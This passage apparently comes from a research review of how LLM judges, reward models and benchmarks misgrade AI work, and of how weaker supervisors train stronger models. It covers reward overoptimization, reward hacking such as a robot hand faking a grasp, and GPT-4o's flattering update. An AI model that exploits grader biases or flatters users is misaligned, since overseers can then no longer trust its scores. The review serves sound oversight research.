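One control for self-preference compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answers with how often it chooses other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after this control. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, measured self-preference fell from 65 points to 23. The control may remove too much if the other model writes like the judge, because the judge may then favour both models' answers.

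These judges are a generation or more old. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

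The answer is the same in both terms, so its quality cancels out. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but they already ranked those answers about second, so a much larger gap was hardly possible.

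The eight judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because they gave them an average rank of about 3.4, and the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so one of the judges might still have detected a merit that the others missed.

Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent it. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or to their own idea of what a good answer contains. When a judge's own answer competes with a better one, self-preference harms the better answer, because the judge's answer can only move up the ranking by moving others down. Giving judges a reference answer may prevent this, as *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when they had one.

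### Shared errors

A developer can avoid direct self-preference by choosing a judge that isn't among the models being graded. But the judge will still accept a wrong answer from any model if it would give the same answer itself. Suppose a model gets 20 questions wrong, and the judge would give the same wrong answer to 12 of them. If the judge grades by comparing the model's answers with its own, it rejects only the other 8, for a true negative rate of 40%.

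Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same formula as kappa, except that chance agreement allows for how accurate the models are. For questions with n options, and models that are right with average probabilities a₁ and a₂, it is

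chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both happen to choose the same wrong option. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.28. (Observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one.)

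Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without a reference answer. They measured each model's similarity to the judge separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself. With the models' accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

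A judge's bias toward similar models can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A model that is better than the judge but makes different mistakes can therefore score below a weaker one that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

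The study also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, choosing a judge as capable as the model it grades won't remove the mistakes they share.

Adding more judges may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 verdicts that a specialised grading model had got wrong on medical conversations. Three ordinary judge models repeated its mistakes in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if the judges erred independently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that the votes of nine frontier judges count for only about as much as two independent ones. By the usual formula for equally correlated votes, the average correlation between pairs of these judges would be about 0.44.

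### Style, length and confident wording

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judge models two solutions to a maths problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The researchers could predict 70–75% of the verdicts from simple features of the writing, such as common sequences of nouns and verbs. This doesn't prove that the judges relied on style. Stronger models write differently and are right more often, so style would also partly predict the verdicts of a judge that checked every step.

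Better evidence comes from the problems on which exactly one solution was correct. When the stronger of the two models wrote the correct solution, the judges did well, and the best sometimes approached 100% accuracy. When the weaker model wrote it, the judges were often right less than 20% of the time. They seem to have given the stronger model credit for how its solutions looked.

Even so, the judges consistently picked the better model overall. For example, suppose the stronger model is right on 80 of 100 such problems, and a judge picks its solution on 76 of those 80 and on 17 of the 20 where it is wrong. The judge ranks the two models correctly but gives the stronger one 93 wins instead of 80. It is right 79 times, one fewer than if it had always picked the stronger model without reading the solutions. Stephan and colleagues likewise found that their judges were of little use for choosing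 the better answer to a particular problem.

Answer length has a large effect on how recent judges rank answers. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Some of that gain may be deserved, since longer medical answers can be more complete. But they also cite an experiment in which some judges gave high scores to long answers even when researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions.

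A cleaner test adds padding that repeats what the answer already contains. *BabelJudge* (2026) ran this test on the small judge Qwen2.5-7B and measured a susceptibility to padding of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found the bias in three of four judges, but not in Skywork.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested other surface cues. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, then scored them again with the same content but different framing. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered scores by 1.56 points on average, and a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered them, by about half a point. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised scores by about 0.8, and more scholarly wording raised them by about 0.2. Adding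 an academic citation made almost no difference.

Across all the cues, unfavourable framing lowered the seven judges' average scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, with GPT-4.1 affected least. The claim of careful revision had the largest positive effect. It is the cue closest to the assertive wording that misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, though not quite the same. Any producer can claim careful revision, whether or not the work is good, so this bias doesn't reliably reward good work.

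### Leniency without a reference answer

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some tests, and human graders who checked a sample generally agreed with the changed verdicts. Judges that give ratings instead of verdicts have a similar tendency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings from 12 judges bunched near the top of the scale.

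Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much this matters for a current frontier judge. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency is for cells made in a certain way, and calculated the correct answers from records of 45,441 devices. Six systems, all built on the same small language model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. In each table entry, the first number is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, and the second is the share of correct answers it rejected.

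| Judge | With the answer key | With the material the system had retrieved | With the question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% / 2.3% | 8.9% / 33.2% | 11.1% / 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% / 16.6% | 30.1% / 40.9% | 45.7% / 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% / 7.3% | 25.6% / 44.5% | 58.0% / 22.4% |

Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 looked fairly strict overall but was lenient with the best system, which could query the database of devices and was right 52.6% of the time. Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's mistakes, compared with 6–11% for systems that searched the text of papers. It therefore gave the best system a score of 66.4%, almost 14 points too high. Seeing the database queries and their results helped Opus find some of the mistakes, such as calculating a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, versus 0.8% with the key.

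The two Qwen judges ranked the worst system first when they had no answer key. That system answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers, so leniency doesn't always favour the stronger system.

A judge can be lenient because it never tests the work independently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges assessed solutions to puzzles where the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. For at least 89% of the wrong solutions they accepted, the judges had adopted the producer's rule and followed its worked examples without checking the rule on a grid the producer hadn't used.

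Judges can also fill in steps that the producer left out. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 13 mistakes by a model that checked mathematical proofs. In 10 of them, the model had accepted a proof that was missing an important step. Most of these proofs used an approach that could have worked if completed. A strong producer probably writes more proofs with a sensible plan and a gap than a weak one does.

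*Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol, or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning, raised the average share of wrong answers accepted to 80.6% when Llama-3-70B was the judge and 14.6% when GPT-4o was.

### Rejecting correct but unfamiliar answers

The solar-cell table also shows the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of the correct answers, mostly because it could not confirm them. With the retrieved material it rejected 33.2%, but these rejections roughly balanced the wrong answers it accepted. The total score it reported, 20.8%, was therefore almost exactly the true 20.4%, and anyone who checked only that score would have thought the judge was excellent.

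Some graders are heavily biased towards rejection. *Checking the Checkers* describes a reward model for maths, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers had made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, so the wrong answers may have been unusually easy to catch.

Unusual presentation causes some of these rejections. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best small judges occasionally rejected correct solutions to competition maths problems that used uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation, though 60–65% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. The proof checker in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* rejected two valid proofs because they reused an argument by analogy without spelling it out.

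Replacing the judge with a fixed rule can make this problem worse. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a rule-based maths checker with GPT-5.5. In about 68% of the cases where GPT-5.5 accepted an answer and the checker rejected it, either the checker couldn't read or match a correct answer, or the reference answer was faulty. The checker misgraded about 8.7% of responses overall, but only 0.7% on a competition where every answer is a whole number. Model judges made the opposite error, giving credit for unfinished work.

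A reference answer can also lead a judge to reject good work when a task has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. When judges checked summaries against a reference summary, they faulted more of the correct sentences, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A judge may also fail to follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that scores became unreliable when the researchers replaced the reference with one that contradicted what the judge had learned in training. The same could happen when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, and a judge is more likely to be wrong on questions beyond its ability.

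None of these studies compared how judges rate familiar and unfamiliar derivations of the same correct result, so the evidence that judges reject original methods is much weaker than the evidence that they reject what they can't confirm.

### Inside a biased judge

Xu and colleagues also recorded the numbers that three open judges computed internally as they read answers with and without a surface cue that changes the score. Each cue shifted these numbers in a characteristic direction, most distinctly in the models' later layers.

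They then altered the numbers directly. Adding the shift while the judge read an unmodified answer lowered the answer's score, as the cue would have done. Subtracting it while the judge read an answer containing the cue brought the score back close to the original. A random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, and the shift belonging to a different cue had less than half. These internal features therefore influence the score, although the same bias may also arise in other ways.

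Altering them reduced the bias, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers tested three unfavourable cues and corrected only answers whose scores the cue had already lowered by at least two points. They knew which cue was present and chose the correction's layer and strength to suit it. They describe the method as a way to test causes and don't propose it as a remedy. The experiment also wasn't designed to show whether a judge would catch more wrong answers after the correction.

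The same measurements could at least be used to warn when a cue would lower a score. On three new sets of questions, a simple formula based on them predicted this with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model given only the text reached about 0.63.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied a different fault, that a judge's verdict can depend on the form of the question. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In five open models, they found that a shared set of components computes the judgement, and separate components then turn it into a rating or a yes-or-no answer. Switching off the shared components left the models unable to judge properly, but in four of the five it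 harmed factual knowledge less than switching off an equal number of random components.

They locate the inconsistency mainly in the later components, so reading the judgement before it reaches those components could make a judge more consistent. This wouldn't help if the judgement itself were wrong, as it would be if the judge shared the producer's mistake.

### Which biases need a capability gap

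Leniency and the rejection of correct answers depend most on a capability gap. Claude Opus 5.5 is far stronger than the model that wrote the solar-cell answers, but only that model could query the database, so it presumably had the advantage on those questions. Giving Opus the answer key removed nearly all of both errors. Based on Roytburg and colleagues' control, much of what earlier studies called self-preference also seems to come from questions the judge can't answer.

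The rest of self-preference would probably remain even if the judge were as capable as the model it grades, since Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in all eight models, including the one whose answers ranked highest. Equally capable models can also make the same error if they share a misconception. Framing and length can change a score even when the judge could have solved the problem, though a judge that can check the answer has less reason to rely on them.

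When a producer is better than its judge, some of these biases raise its scores and others lower them. The biases are measured on different scales, so their sizes can't be added together. The table gives the clearest measurement of each.

| Bias | Test | Size | Effect on strong work | Without a capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Compare an answer's rank from its own model with its rank from seven others | 1.22 places out of eight on average (0.32 to 2.94) | Lowers its rank if the judge's own answer competes | Remains |
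| Shared errors | Correlate scores with similarity to the judge, allowing for accuracy | Correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 | Raises its score if it makes the judge's mistakes, and otherwise favours its rivals | Remains |
| Style of the stronger model | Look at pairs in which only the weaker model is right | Judges often right less than 20% of the time | Raises its score | Probably shrinks |
| Length | Compare longer and shorter answers to the same question | 1.31 places per doubling, partly deserved | Raises its rank if it is longer | Remains |
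| Framing | Add a cue and keep the content | −0.36 to −0.94 points out of 10 for unfavourable cues | Lowers or raises its score, depending on the cue | Remains |
| Leniency | Grade the same answers with and without a key | Claude Opus 5.5 accepts 46.6% of the best system's mistakes, or 0.8% with the key | Raises its score | Mostly disappears |
| Rejection of correct answers | Grade the same answers with and without a key | Claude Opus 5.5 rejects 30.7% of correct answers, or 2.3% with the key | Lowers its score | Mostly disappears, except for unusual notation |

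## Training experiments with reward models weaker than the model they train

Training makes a model produce more of what the reward model overrates, so the harm depends on how strongly it is optimized for the reward model's scores. Researchers have measured this effect with graders whose errors they could check.

### Fitting a reward model and training against it

To build a reward model, developers usually start with a language model and add a component that turns its internal numbers into a single score, the reward. They then give it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer the grader chose. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two rewards into a probability:

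P(A is chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The penalty for each recorded choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Fitting adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

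The formula depends only on which answers graders chose. If they preferred a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, a reward model that fits their choices well will also score the mistake higher.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the producer writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the producer to make high-reward answers more probable. Both methods move the outputs away from those of the starting model. Researchers usually measure this distance by the KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over answers produced by the new method. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

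Selecting for reward also selects for errors in the reward. Suppose a reward is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of an answer is then

expected quality = reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variance, an answer with a reward of 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Quality improves less than the reward suggests, but more training still makes the answers better.

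True quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse in the outputs that training reaches. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The producer then writes answers longer than any that graders compared, and the extra length doesn't improve them.

### Rise and fall of the true reward

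Measuring this with people would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a producer with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model.

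The small models' rewards kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early improvement, and β describes how fast overoptimisation cancels it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 for the best of 22,000 answers, and to zero for the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

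Larger reward models withstood optimization better. As size increased, β shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of size, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles both the peak gain and the value of d where it occurs. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

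Gao and colleagues found that a larger producer did not make overoptimisation worse. They compared the 1.2-billion-parameter producer with one of 6 billion, using a reward model of only 12 million parameters. The larger producer gained less because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the small reward model overstated its gains by almost the same amount. This is some evidence against the idea that a wider capability gap always makes a reward model easier to exploit. However, the comparison covers only two producers, and neither could deliberately manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for producers that can.

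Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In this experiment, the penalty improved the gold reward no more than stopping training early would have, although this may depend on the training settings.

### What later work has changed

Some newer methods train a producer directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation still occurs with these methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human ones. Correcting for answer length did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

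Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit, so extra comparisons don't raise it when K is small. When there are few comparisons, extra training can't raise it either and risks overoptimisation.

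Adding comparisons brings steeply diminishing returns. When the number of comparisons sets the limit, doubling that limit requires raising the number to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter producer wrote the answers, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports diminishing returns more clearly than it supports the exact formula. However, the square-root curve fit significantly better for the two larger reward models when the labels contained no noise. They selected or reweighted answers the producer had already written,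 and did not train it.

### What a stand-in for human judgement can show

A gold model can label hundreds of thousands of pairs, so researchers can trace the whole rise and fall of its reward as they optimise against a reward model trained on those labels. These experiments measure how far the reward model departs from the gold model, but not whether the gold model's labels were right.

In one example of this problem, Gao and colleagues gave the producer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model to choose among increasing numbers of answers.

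| Answer chosen | Number of answers to choose from | Small model's reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sponge | 10 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| A tornado | 100 | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| A pothole | 30,000 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model gave the tornado a lower score, but it scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's answer. An experiment that treats the gold reward as truth therefore counts the pothole as an improvement.

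People make such mistakes too, and Wen and colleagues found that they may make more of them when judging a model trained with RLHF. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the gold model had scored that trick highly, their method would have recorded it as a success. With a fallible human grader, true quality could therefore start to fall sooner than the gold curves indicate.

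Gao and colleagues also built the gold and small reward models on the same family of language models, so the reward models may share errors. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using Llama for the gold model and Qwen for the others. They also added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gains followed a similar pattern. But this noise was random, whereas a person who can't follow a proof may make the same mistake repeatedly.

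### Judges trained on weaker producers

If a reward model fails on outputs unlike those in its training data, developers can collect new comparisons as the model being trained changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, would add βd ln(k) to the final gain. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last.

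*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges assess outputs from stronger producers. On the same competition-style maths problems, the weak producers answered 17–26% correctly and the strong producers 42–50%. Each judge saw a correct and a wrong answer from the same producer and had to pick the correct one. It got credit only if it picked correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

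The researchers trained each of three judge models in three ways on the weak producers' answers. The first method trained the judge to imitate correct verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o, the second trained it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and the third combined both. In all nine cases, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points when the judges were tested on the strong producers' answers. Training new judges on the strong producers' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table shows results for the combined method.

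| Judge model | Before training: weak → strong producers | Trained on weak producers: weak → strong producers | Trained on strong producers: strong producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% → 27.8% | 58.5% → 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% → 29.1% | 56.7% → 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% → 38.0% | 71.4% → 65.2% | 71.1% |

Outdated training may not be the main reason for the drop, because the judges also did worse on strong producers before any training. The average drop was 3.6 points across the nine trained judges and 3.5 across the three untrained ones. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger producers make mistakes that are harder to spot.

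But a judge can learn to spot them. After training on strong producers' answers, eight of the nine judges were more accurate on those answers than on weak producers' answers. Their accuracy on weak producers' answers ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained on those answers, so they could mostly replace those judges. But the researchers needed an answer key to train them, and nobody has one for work that no available grader can check.

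The capability gap also doesn't predict the size of the drop very well. Mistral-24B had the largest drop, although it answered 42% of the questions correctly itself, about as many as the weakest of the strong producers.

Singh and colleagues also continued training the old judges on strong producers' answers. This raised accuracy on strong answers by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral-24B and 0 for Ministral, while starting again raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points. They reported that continued training removed most of the advantage of starting again, but these published accuracies suggest it did not. They seem to have plotted the improvement over the old judge as if it were the advantage that remained. Continued training was also shorter, so more of it might have helped.

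On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the drops were only 0.1 to 1.8 points. New questions could lower a judge's score more than new producers do. When judging strong producers' answers to the maths problems, the best Mistral-24B judge scored 81.3% on questions from its training and 71.1% on new ones.

### Students that surpass their supervisors

A model trained on a weak grader's labels need not copy all the grader's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on gold labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained the strong model on gold labels instead, to estimate its best possible performance, or ceiling. They measured

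share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 72%, the share is 12/20, or 0.6. A share of 1 means that the student reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes, and 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor.

A student can do better than its supervisor because it may already understand the task from its earlier training, so the labels only have to show it what to do. Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets a random fifth wrong. A student that understands the reviews will find no pattern in these errors, and the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is the correct one. But if the supervisor takes every sarcastic review literally, the student can learn to do the same, even though it recognises sarcasm. Burns and colleagues note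 that weak models' errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to remove than random ones.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions, which let it depart from the supervisor's labels more often. The trained models recovered much less of the gap when they had to predict which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, which is what reward models do. None of the methods worked consistently on every kind of task.

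The experiment may also have been easier than supervising a model that surpasses people. GPT-4 was trained on huge amounts of text by people who could do these tasks, while nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A future model may also have learned so much about human behaviour that it can imitate its human graders' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's.

In later papers, results also depend on the size of the gap between supervisor and student and on how the student learns. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker on an image-recognition test. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training a strong model to directly imitate a weaker one pulls the strong model down towards the weaker one's level and damages abilities it already had. The paper instead compares two weak models,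 one better at the task than the other, and trains the student on the difference between them.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reviews research that found a supervisor's confident mistakes especially harmful when new examples differ from those it learned on. The paper proposes learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (2026) also selects the most useful labels, and uses them to train models that grade the individual steps of biological reasoning.

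Theorists have found conditions under which the student should outperform its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a simple kind of neural network in which wider networks are stronger. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. In other cases, the student improves less on its supervisor or not at all. The outcome depends partly on when training stops, because a student that trains for too long may learn the supervisor's errors.

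Other explanations assume that the student has more capacity than its supervisor or a stronger preference for simple solutions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also considers a student and supervisor that choose from the same set of solutions, with the student trained to completion. These explanations help show why a student can improve on its labels, but they don't predict how much a language model would gain from a particular human grader.

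### Why a more accurate grader can be a worse teacher

People usually measure a reward model's accuracy by the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. This ignores how far apart the two rewards are, which affects what the producer learns. For one common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(b × reward)

where b is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting model is smaller. Suppose b is 1, and the producer's answers to each question are either right, 10% of the time, or wrong in one particular way. A reward model that always scores the right answer higher, but only by 0.1 points, raises the producer's accuracy to just 10.9%. Another reward model scores the right answer 3 points higher on 90% of questions and the wrong answer 3 points higher on the rest. It raises accuracy to about 62%.

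The perfectly accurate reward model trains the model less effectively here because it scores right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones. The developer could fix this by increasing b. But if a reward model scores right answers only slightly higher on some questions and makes large errors on others, a larger b also makes those errors more harmful.

A highly accurate reward model can also have a rare but serious fault. Imagine a reward model that ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives the highest possible reward to one kind of worthless answer, which the producer writes once in 10,000 attempts. It would rank about 99.98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-100 sampling would pick a worthless answer about 1% of the time, but best-of-100,000 sampling would almost always pick one.

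The most accurate supervisor may not produce the best student. A student may learn a task almost perfectly from a supervisor that gets a random quarter of the labels wrong, but copy every mistake of one that gets only a tenth wrong, always on the same kind of question. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a supervisor should also be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

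Accuracy on new pairs is still useful, especially when the reward models are similar. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same average loss on new pairs hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size. The loss depends on the gap between the two answers' scores as well as which score is higher, so it contains more information than accuracy.

The ranking of two reward models can also depend on the answers a developer tests them on. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score an answer by how much training changed its probability. They trained both kinds on the same data, from the same starting models. The implicit models did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, because they relied more on the exact words. On maths and programming, which were not in the training data, they did as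 well or better. A test on old answers therefore can't settle which reward model will work best for training, because the model being trained will soon write different answers.

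## Evidence from leaderboards, benchmarks and expert review in use

Most grading takes place without anyone testing the graders. Companies rank models by public votes, score them against answer keys and ask experts to review their work, and occasionally someone discovers that the grades were wrong. Unlike most experiments, these cases involve recent models and ordinary working conditions. But they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed, so they can show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

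### Public votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns visitors' votes into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry formula. Visitors may prefer a reply because it is long or neatly formatted, so in 2024 the site's operators introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B + γ × style difference)))

The style difference covers length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and the operators estimate γ and the models' scores together from the votes. Suppose γ for length is 0.25 and A's reply is one unit longer. If the models have equal scores, A should win 56% of the votes, and the formula attributes the extra 6 percentage points to length rather than to A.

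In the first rankings adjusted for style, length had a much larger effect than formatting. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This fits the style bias found in controlled tests, but these conversations have no gold labels, so we can't tell which ranking is more accurate. A longer reply may win because it contains something the visitor needed, and the adjustment removes credit for that too.

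Training on users' ratings can also do harm. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. It also said such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

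The ratings may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good separately. The new version also did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, so neither caught the problem. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The users who rated replies could probably recognise flattery, but one friendly reply can deserve a thumbs-up, and the problem may only become obvious over many conversations.

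### Faulty answer keys

Answer keys and tests still depend on the people who write them, even if they seem safer than a vote. Their mistakes matter more as models improve, because a weak model usually fails the affected questions anyway, while a strong model gives the right answer and is marked wrong.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. When Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the next month, together 42% of the original 350.

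The two reviews may have counted different things as errors, but the difference between 5% and 42% suggests that the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. On the corrected set, every model's score rose and the ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if the old key had rejected right answers from all of them. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers. If the old key had been wrong for all 147 faulty problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some errors may remain, because a model helping with the review could make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer.

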